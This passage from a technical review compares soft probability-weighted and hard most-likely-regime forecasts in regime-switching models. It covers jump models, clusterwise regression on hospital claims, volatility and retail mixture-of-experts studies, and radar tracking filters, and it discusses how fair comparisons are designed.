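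An investor who uses soft weights makes small trades every period, while one who uses hard labels makes rare, large trades as long as the probability stays away from one half. If trading costs are proportional to the amount traded, both investors pay the same when the probability rises steadily from 0 to 1. With a fixed fee per trade, the soft-weight investor pays more because they trade more often.

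Statistical jump models, the penalised version of k-means, make hard labels steadier. They choose the centres and the sequence of labels that minimise

sum of ½ × (distance to the assigned centre)² + λ × number of changes

where λ is the jump penalty. Suppose the centres are at 1 and −1, the process has been in the first regime, and the next observation is −0.5. Moving to the second regime lowers the distance term from 1.125 to 0.125, a gain of 1. With a penalty of 3.5, the label changes only after four such observations in a row. An observation of −3 would lower the distance term by 6 and change the label at once, so the delay depends on how strong the evidence is.

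*Fitting Jump Models* (2017) shows that a hidden Markov model is a special case of a jump model, in which the penalty for each transition is minus the logarithm of its probability. If both regimes have a staying probability of 0.95, the penalty for changing regime is log(0.95/0.05) = 2.9 higher than the penalty for staying. In a jump model, the analyst chooses the penalty to keep the regime labels steady, so it can be much higher than any plausible transition probability would imply.

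Shu, Yu and Mulvey (2024), in *Downside Risk Reduction Using Regime-Switching Signals*, compared a hidden Markov model with a jump model on daily stock indices. Their strategy holds the index in the good regime and a risk-free asset in the bad one. Both models use hard labels and a moving window of 3,000 days. For the S&P 500 from 1982 to 2023, the hidden Markov model changed regime 8.5 times a year. Averaging its labels over 20 days reduced this to 2.0 but delayed the signal by at least ten days. The jump model changed regime 9.7 times a year with no penalty, 2.7 times with a penalty of 5 and 0.5 times with a penalty of 70.

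The next table gives results for 1990–2023, after trading costs of 0.1% per one-way trade. Every month, Shu and colleagues reset the amount of smoothing for both models to the value that had given the best Sharpe ratio over the previous eight years. Turnover is the share of the portfolio that the investor buys and sells each year.

| Index | Sharpe, index held throughout | Sharpe, hidden Markov | Sharpe, jump model | Turnover, hidden Markov | Turnover, jump model |
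|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 141% | 44% |
| DAX | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.44 | 246% | 170% |
| Nikkei 225 | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.31 | 290% | 72% |

The jump model did better on all three indices, but lower trading costs explain little of its advantage. For the S&P 500, purchases and sales totalled 282% of the portfolio a year with the hidden Markov model and 88% with the jump model. At 0.1% per trade, the lower turnover saved about 0.2 percentage points a year, while annual returns were 8.5% with the hidden Markov model and 11.2% with the jump model.

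Most of the advantage must come from holding the index at better times, and the jump penalty may not be the only cause. The hidden Markov model used only daily returns, whereas the jump model used three smoothed measures of risk and return. Shu and colleagues acknowledge that jump models given only the returns perform much like hidden Markov models.

Steady labels are also useful to investors who cannot trade immediately. When the delay before trading on the DAX rose from one day to ten, the Sharpe ratio fell from 0.35 to 0.12 with the hidden Markov model and from 0.44 to 0.29 with the jump model. However, steady labels are slower to reflect a change of regime. In the 2020 crash, a jump model with a penalty of 50 detected both the start and the end about half a month late. Trading on its labels avoided a loss of around 20% but missed part of the rebound.

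There is less evidence on whether soft weights would have done better. Shu and colleagues cite earlier work in which gradually adjusting the share of stocks with the forecast probability performed about as well as switching between all stocks and none. They also found no significant difference between jump models that use hard labels and those that use probabilities, but their strategy is all-or-nothing, so it discards most of the extra information in the probabilities.

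The fuzzy jump model of Cortese and colleagues steadies soft weights in a similar way. To compute the penalty for each date, it adds up the absolute changes in the weights since the previous date, squares the total and multiplies it by λ.

Suppose state 1 had a weight of 0.90 yesterday, and today's observation is at a distance of 0.6 from state 1's centre and 0.2 from the other state's centre. With a fuzziness parameter of 2 and no penalty, state 1's weight would drop to 0.25. With a penalty λ of 0.2, and yesterday's weight held fixed, it would drop only to 0.58. An investor who followed the weights would then trade about a third of the portfolio instead of two thirds, and would trade even less if the next observation pointed back to state 1.

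Squaring makes the penalty smaller for gradual changes. With two states, the penalty for a complete switch in one day is 4λ, but the total for the same switch in ten equal steps is only 0.4λ. The penalty therefore suits an investor whose trading costs rise faster than the size of the trade, as they can when large orders move the price. An investor with proportional costs pays the same for ten small steps as for one large one, and saves only when the penalty prevents trades that would soon have been reversed.

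## What have comparisons on data found?

Most comparisons on real data favour mixing the regimes' forecasts over committing to the most likely regime, but few change only this choice. In the comparison that best isolates it, on health insurance claims, mixing beat committing by a wide margin when the regimes were hard to identify and made no difference when they were easy to identify. Tests on time series usually also change the regimes, the fitted equations or the training, and some of them favour committing.

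### What a fair test needs

A fair test uses the same regimes, regime-specific predictors and predicted probabilities for the soft and hard forecasts, and scores both on later data.

Keeping the predictors fixed is hardest in a mixture of experts, a neural network made up of several smaller ones. The experts correspond to the regimes' equations, and another network, the gate, sets their weights. *Mixture-of-Experts for Time Series Analysis* (2026), a survey, distinguishes dense gates, which weight every expert, from sparse gates, which use only those with the highest weights. A sparse gate that picks a single expert is like committing to the most likely regime. But the gate and the experts are usually trained together, so using a different gate also produces different experts.

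Joint training can hide the effect of the weights. *A Context-aware Gated Convex Mixtures of LSTM Experts for Nonlinear System Identification* (2026) compares two soft rules for weighting experts on a system that switches between regimes. When every expert had trained on the full data, the rules produced similar weights and the choice between them made little difference. But when the experts specialised first and then stayed fixed, one rule had a mean squared error of 0.0016 and the other 0.0082.

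The probabilities must also come from past data alone, which rules out smoothed ones. Lee (2026) points out in *Source Exclusion in Regime-Gated Forecasting* that even filtered probabilities can depend on later data if the analyst used the whole evaluation period to estimate the model's parameters or scale the data.

Rare regimes need a separate rule for setting weights. *FACTS-MAS* (2026) describes a system that combines several sources of evidence and can weight them differently in each regime. For housing data, it uses regime-specific weights only if at least 13 weeks of validation data come from that regime. Otherwise, it uses weights from the full history. An earlier version lacked this rule and gave every source equal weight when a regime had no validation data. This affected 780 test cells and made the regime-specific weights look more useful than they were.

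Even a perfectly matched test needs a lot of data. In the running example, committing raises the MSFE from 0.52 to 0.55 when the current regime is known. Squared errors vary so much from date to date that this difference reaches two standard errors only after more than 300 forecasts, or about 80 years of quarterly data. A single macroeconomic series is therefore unlikely to show which method forecasts better.

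### Insurance claims

In *Novel Prediction Techniques Based on Clusterwise Linear Regression*, Gitman, Lei and colleagues (2018) predicted the length of hospital stays from about 400,000 insurance claims. Clusterwise linear regression sorts the claims into clusters so that a separate regression in each one fits as closely as possible. The sorting uses the length of stay, which is unknown for a new claim, so a random forest classifier estimates the probability of each cluster from the claim's other information.

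The hard rule uses the regression for the most likely cluster, and the soft rule averages all the regressions, weighted by the estimated probabilities. Both rules use the same clusters, regressions and classifier. A penalty, γ, controls how compact the clusters are. Raising it makes the clusters easier to tell apart but generally makes the regressions fit less well.

The table gives the share of variance explained (R²) in the quarter of the claims set aside for testing. A single linear regression for all claims has an R² of 0.30.

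| Clusters | Penalty γ | Labels predicted correctly | R² if labels were known | R², hard | R², soft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 87% | 0.77 | 0.21 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 50 | 95% | 0.54 | 0.24 | 0.34 |
| 2 | 100 | 97% | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 99% | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 8 | 0 | 38% | 0.96 | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| 8 | 10 | 86% | 0.88 | 0.19 | 0.39 |
| 8 | 100 | 98% | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| 8 | 1,000 | 99% | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.34 |

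In the first row, the classifier is right 87% of the time, yet the hard rule does worse than a regression without clusters. Its mean squared error is 0.79 of the outcome's variance, 32% above the soft rule's 0.60. With the correct labels the error would be 0.23, so the 13% of labels that are wrong add 0.56. On average, each wrong label adds about 4.3 times the outcome's variance to that claim's squared error.

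With eight clusters and no penalty, the classifier is wrong more often than right, but the soft rule still has an R² of 0.38. The R² of 0.96 with known labels doesn't mean the clusters are real regimes. Gitman and colleagues note that this kind of clustering can produce very high R² values even from unrelated data, because it groups cases with similar outcomes.

The soft rule's advantage shrinks as the labels become easier to predict. With two clusters, it falls from 0.19 to 0.06 when accuracy reaches 97%, and to zero at 99%. By then the clusters also help little, since even the correct labels raise the R² only from 0.30 to 0.33. The soft rule does best with clusters that the hard rule cannot use, so an analyst who picks clusters to suit a hard forecast may lose most of the potential gain from a soft one.

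These are separate claims rather than a time series, so the test has no persistence or transition matrix. Gitman and colleagues also formed the clusters from all the claims, including the test claims. This may make both rules look more accurate than they are, but it doesn't obviously favor either.

They also tested three smaller public data sets, on Boston house prices, abalone and car fuel economy, with two classifiers for each. In all six cases, the best single model used soft weights. But when they averaged ten models from different random starts, the best version used hard labels in three of the six. The ten models often disagree about the clusters, so an average of their hard predictions is already a kind of soft prediction.

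### Why the distance weights failed

Gitman and colleagues also tried a version that replaces the classifier with distances to the cluster centres. With two clusters and a penalty of 100, the nearest centre was the right one for 97% of the claims, and the hard rule had an R² of 0.28. Weighting the two regressions by distance gave an R² of −2.04, so the squared error was about three times what it would have been if every prediction had been the average stay.

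The printed formula divides the distance to each centre by the sum of the distances, so it gives more weight to clusters that are farther away. With two clusters, a claim exactly at one centre would get zero weight on its own cluster. The appendix only refers back to this formula, so it is unclear whether the experiments used it or the printed version contains an error. Gitman and colleagues don't mention the reversal, and attribute the failure to a poorly justified use of distances.

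Nearly equal weights could explain most of the failure under either formula. The claims have 146 features, enough to make the distances to the two centres very similar. At this setting, each wrong label adds eight to nine times the outcome's variance to the squared error. If the two regressions are about that far apart for the other claims, a forecast with equal weights misses by half the gap every time, and the R² would be about −1.6. The hard rule may have done better here simply because the cluster was almost certain and the weights were much too close to equal.

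### Stock market volatility

Blake and colleagues forecast S&P 500 volatility from 2014 to 2025, comparing their two clustering methods, one hard and one soft, with a soft hidden Markov model and a linear autoregression. The linear model predicts volatility from its averages over the past day, week and month.

The table gives their mean squared errors in the paper's units. The first three columns are for ordinary forecasts. In the last two, the models forecast later days using their own earlier forecasts of volatility and the VIX, an index of the volatility implied by option prices.

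| Method | Rule | Before COVID | COVID | After COVID | COVID, recursive, 5 days | COVID, recursive, 10 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | None | 3.40 | 35.35 | 8.63 | 80.5 | 155.0 |
| Hidden Markov | Soft | 3.12 | 36.22 | 7.66 | 88.0 | 149.7 |
| Distribution clusters | Hard | 3.55 | 33.59 | 7.91 | 57.3 | 77.9 |
| Coefficient clusters | Soft | 3.11 | 31.91 | 7.60 | 116.5 | 391.1 |

Coefficient clustering had the lowest squared error in all three periods of ordinary forecasts, 8.5 to 12% below the linear model. But the linear model had a slightly lower average percentage error during COVID, and the hidden Markov model had a slightly lower one afterwards. The regimes may not account for all of the improvement in squared error. Adding inputs such as the VIX to the linear model lowered its squared error by about 6% over the whole sample, and Blake and colleagues acknowledge that the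 regime models improve only marginally on that version.

The hard method clearly performed best in the table's recursive forecasts for the COVID period, but outside that period it had the largest squared error of the four methods in all eight recursive comparisons.

Soft weights are probably not the main reason for the error of 391.1. When coefficient clustering fed back only its volatility forecasts, its 10-day error during COVID was 101.7, the same as the linear model's. The error almost quadrupled when it fed back its VIX forecasts as well. The recursion also uses the averaged forecast in every regime's equation on the next day, a shortcut that gives wrong answers when lag coefficients switch.

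None of these results isolates the effect of the combination rule, because the methods also differ in other ways. The hard method defines the regimes differently and fits each regression only to the days in its own cluster, while the soft methods weight every day in the window. The hard method's equations also include a measure of sudden price jumps, whereas coefficient clustering uses a measure of extreme returns. Rerunning coefficient clustering with all the weight on the most likely cluster would be a cleaner test.

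Ye and Borde (2026), in *Regime-Gated Residual Mixture-of-Experts for Cross-Sectional Volatility Forecasting*, came closer to a matched test. They forecast the volatility of 1,027 US stocks over the next five days, in 30 consecutive test quarters from 2018 to 2025. One network makes a base forecast and then stays fixed while four experts learn corrections to it. The soft version averages the four corrections. In the hard versions, a learned gate or a fixed rule, such as one based on the stock's sector or volatility, selects one correction.

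The score was the rank correlation between forecast and actual volatility across stocks, averaged over days. It was 0.5469 for the soft version and 0.5435 to 0.5448 for the four hard versions. The differences are small but statistically significant.

The soft version's advantage may have little to do with regimes. The gate's largest weight averaged close to 0.25, the value under equal weighting, and the training procedure penalised the gate for favouring particular experts. Removing the two regime variables from the gate lowered the score only to 0.5466. The advantage therefore seems to come more from averaging four imprecise corrections. Each version also trained its own experts, so the predictors differed too.

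### Where hard selection did better

Muşat and Căbuz (2026), in *Switch-Hurdle*, found that a network that chooses one expert at a time had lower errors than one that mixes experts when forecasting retail sales, where many products sell nothing on most days. On 30,490 series of daily Walmart sales, replacing the choice with a weighted mix of experts raised a scaled squared-error measure from 0.631 to 0.682. On a sample of their own company's data, total absolute error rose from 57.0% to 59.2% of sales.

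They argue that hard selection makes the experts specialise. This argument concerns fitting the model rather than combining finished forecasts. The experts process the sales history at an early stage of the network and do not forecast sales themselves. During training, the soft probabilities still guide the updates, even though only one expert's output is used. The final stage estimates the probability of a sale and the quantity if there is one, so the network never has to classify a day as having sales or not.

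*Towards a Statistical Understanding of Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) offers a theory that could reconcile the two findings. Under this theory, choosing one expert works well if each region of the input space has a dominant expert, but averaging is necessary where the best local predictor is itself a mixture. The retail network seems closer to the first case, because a single expert in its first layer handled 94% of the inputs from sales spikes. Ye and Borde's gate seems closer to the second, because its weights were nearly equal.

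The theory defines regions by observed inputs, much as a threshold autoregression does. When the regime is hidden, a forecaster who has seen the inputs may still be only 71% sure which equation applies, as in the running example. The best predictor is then a mixture of the equations' forecasts, however specialised the equations are.

Engineers face a similar choice when they track aircraft with radar, using one motion model for steady flight and others for manoeuvres. The standard interacting multiple model (IMM) filter averages the models' estimates, weighted by their probabilities, while a Viterbi tracker follows the single most likely history. Averbuch, Itzikowitz and Kapon (1991) compared the two in *Radar target tracking* and found that how well both performed depended on the difference between the models' accelerations, which corresponds to the regime gap.

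*Estimation & Recognition under Perspective of Random-Fuzzy Dual Interpretation of Unknown Quantity* (2021) proposes an IMM filter that commits to one model at each step. In simulations it performed significantly better than the standard IMM filter, which the paper attributes to the hard decision and a faster response to manoeuvres. The paper argues that the tracker should commit to one model because the aircraft is in only one mode at any moment. However, every regime-switching process is in only one regime at a time, and this fact doesn't identify the current one.

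The standard IMM filter only approximates the optimal average, because an exact calculation would have to follow every possible sequence of modes. The new filter also replaces the transition probabilities with a different measure of uncertainty, so the hard decision may not be the only cause of its success. Its success is therefore evidence only against the standard filter's approximate average, used with one set of transition probabilities.

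### Economic and energy series

Few studies of autoregressions on economic data compare mixing the regimes' forecasts with committing to the most likely regime while keeping everything else the same. Boot and Pick varied the weights used to mix forecasts of US GNP, but did not include a forecast from the most likely regime alone. Oliveira and colleagues changed both the predictors and the rule in their fund portfolios.

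Haase (2024), in *Sum-of-the-Parts Revised*, comes closer to comparing the two approaches. He fitted two-state switching autoregressions to ten economic and financial variables, such as inflation and interest rates, and used their output to forecast US stock returns from 1947 to 2022. The forecasts are weighted averages of past growth in company earnings and in the price–earnings ratio. One version bases the weights on the predicted regime label, and another on the predicted regime probabilities.

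The versions with hard regime labels and soft regime probabilities both did relatively well in recessions, while weights based on the models' densities did better in expansions. At best, the forecasts reduced the squared error by only about 2% relative to the historical average. Haase also keeps the weights as close to equal as the regime prediction allows. This softens the hard label, so a large difference between the two versions was unlikely.

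In energy forecasting, the comparisons are usually between whole models. In *Regime-Aware Conditional Neural Processes with Multi-Criteria Decision Support*, Das and Schlüter (2025) forecast hourly German electricity prices with a separate neural network for each regime and averaged the networks' forecasts using regime weights. They compared this model mainly with a linear autoregression and a neural network, both without regimes. When the forecasts guided the operation of a battery, the linear autoregression often earned the highest profit or had the lowest cost. Das and Schlüter preferred their own model based on a ranking that combined several criteria, but this kind of comparison cannot separate the effect of the regime weights from that of the networks.

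Comparisons on wind power have the same difficulty. *ECTO* (2026) criticises earlier neural methods that form weather regimes by clustering and then keep them fixed while the forecasting model is trained. It trains its own soft gates together with the forecasting model, so any improvement over the earlier methods could come from better regimes, softer weights or both.

### Evidence against using regimes at all

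Sometimes conditioning on regimes doesn't help under any rule. Lee tested whether past daily returns on the value factor (cheap stocks minus expensive ones) improve forecasts of daily returns on the size factor (small companies minus large ones), using only data available at each date. An earlier preprint had reported a regime-dependent link between the two factors. In 2010–2024, including past value returns made the forecasts worse, both in a model without regimes and in two soft forecasts based on hidden Markov models.

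Lee then extended the test to all 30 pairings of six factors in four regional markets. None of the 2,400 comparisons showed a clear direction. This is only weak evidence that the factors contain no useful information, because the test has little power. In simulations of the same size, it detected a strong effect 68% of the time when the observations were independent and never when they were persistent.

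In other simulations by Lee, the added factor did contain useful information, but the fitted hidden Markov forecasts were still worse with it than without it. Estimating more coefficients can add more error than the extra information removes. Bessec and Bouabdallah found that regime-switching models forecast only slightly better than linear models, even when the simulated data switched between regimes.

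Regime variables can also make a model worse when used as ordinary inputs. When Ye and Borde added market and stock volatility to the inputs of a single large network, its rank correlation fell from 0.542 to 0.538, and the number of training runs that failed a stability check rose from 3 to all 30. A linear model with the same added inputs also did slightly worse.

The result of a comparison can depend on the evaluation period, as *Forecasting with Markov switching models* argues for tests dominated by calm decades. Ye and Borde's soft model beat the single large network by 0.005 over the full sample, by 0.021 on the most volatile tenth of days, and by only 0.003 within ten days of a change of regime.
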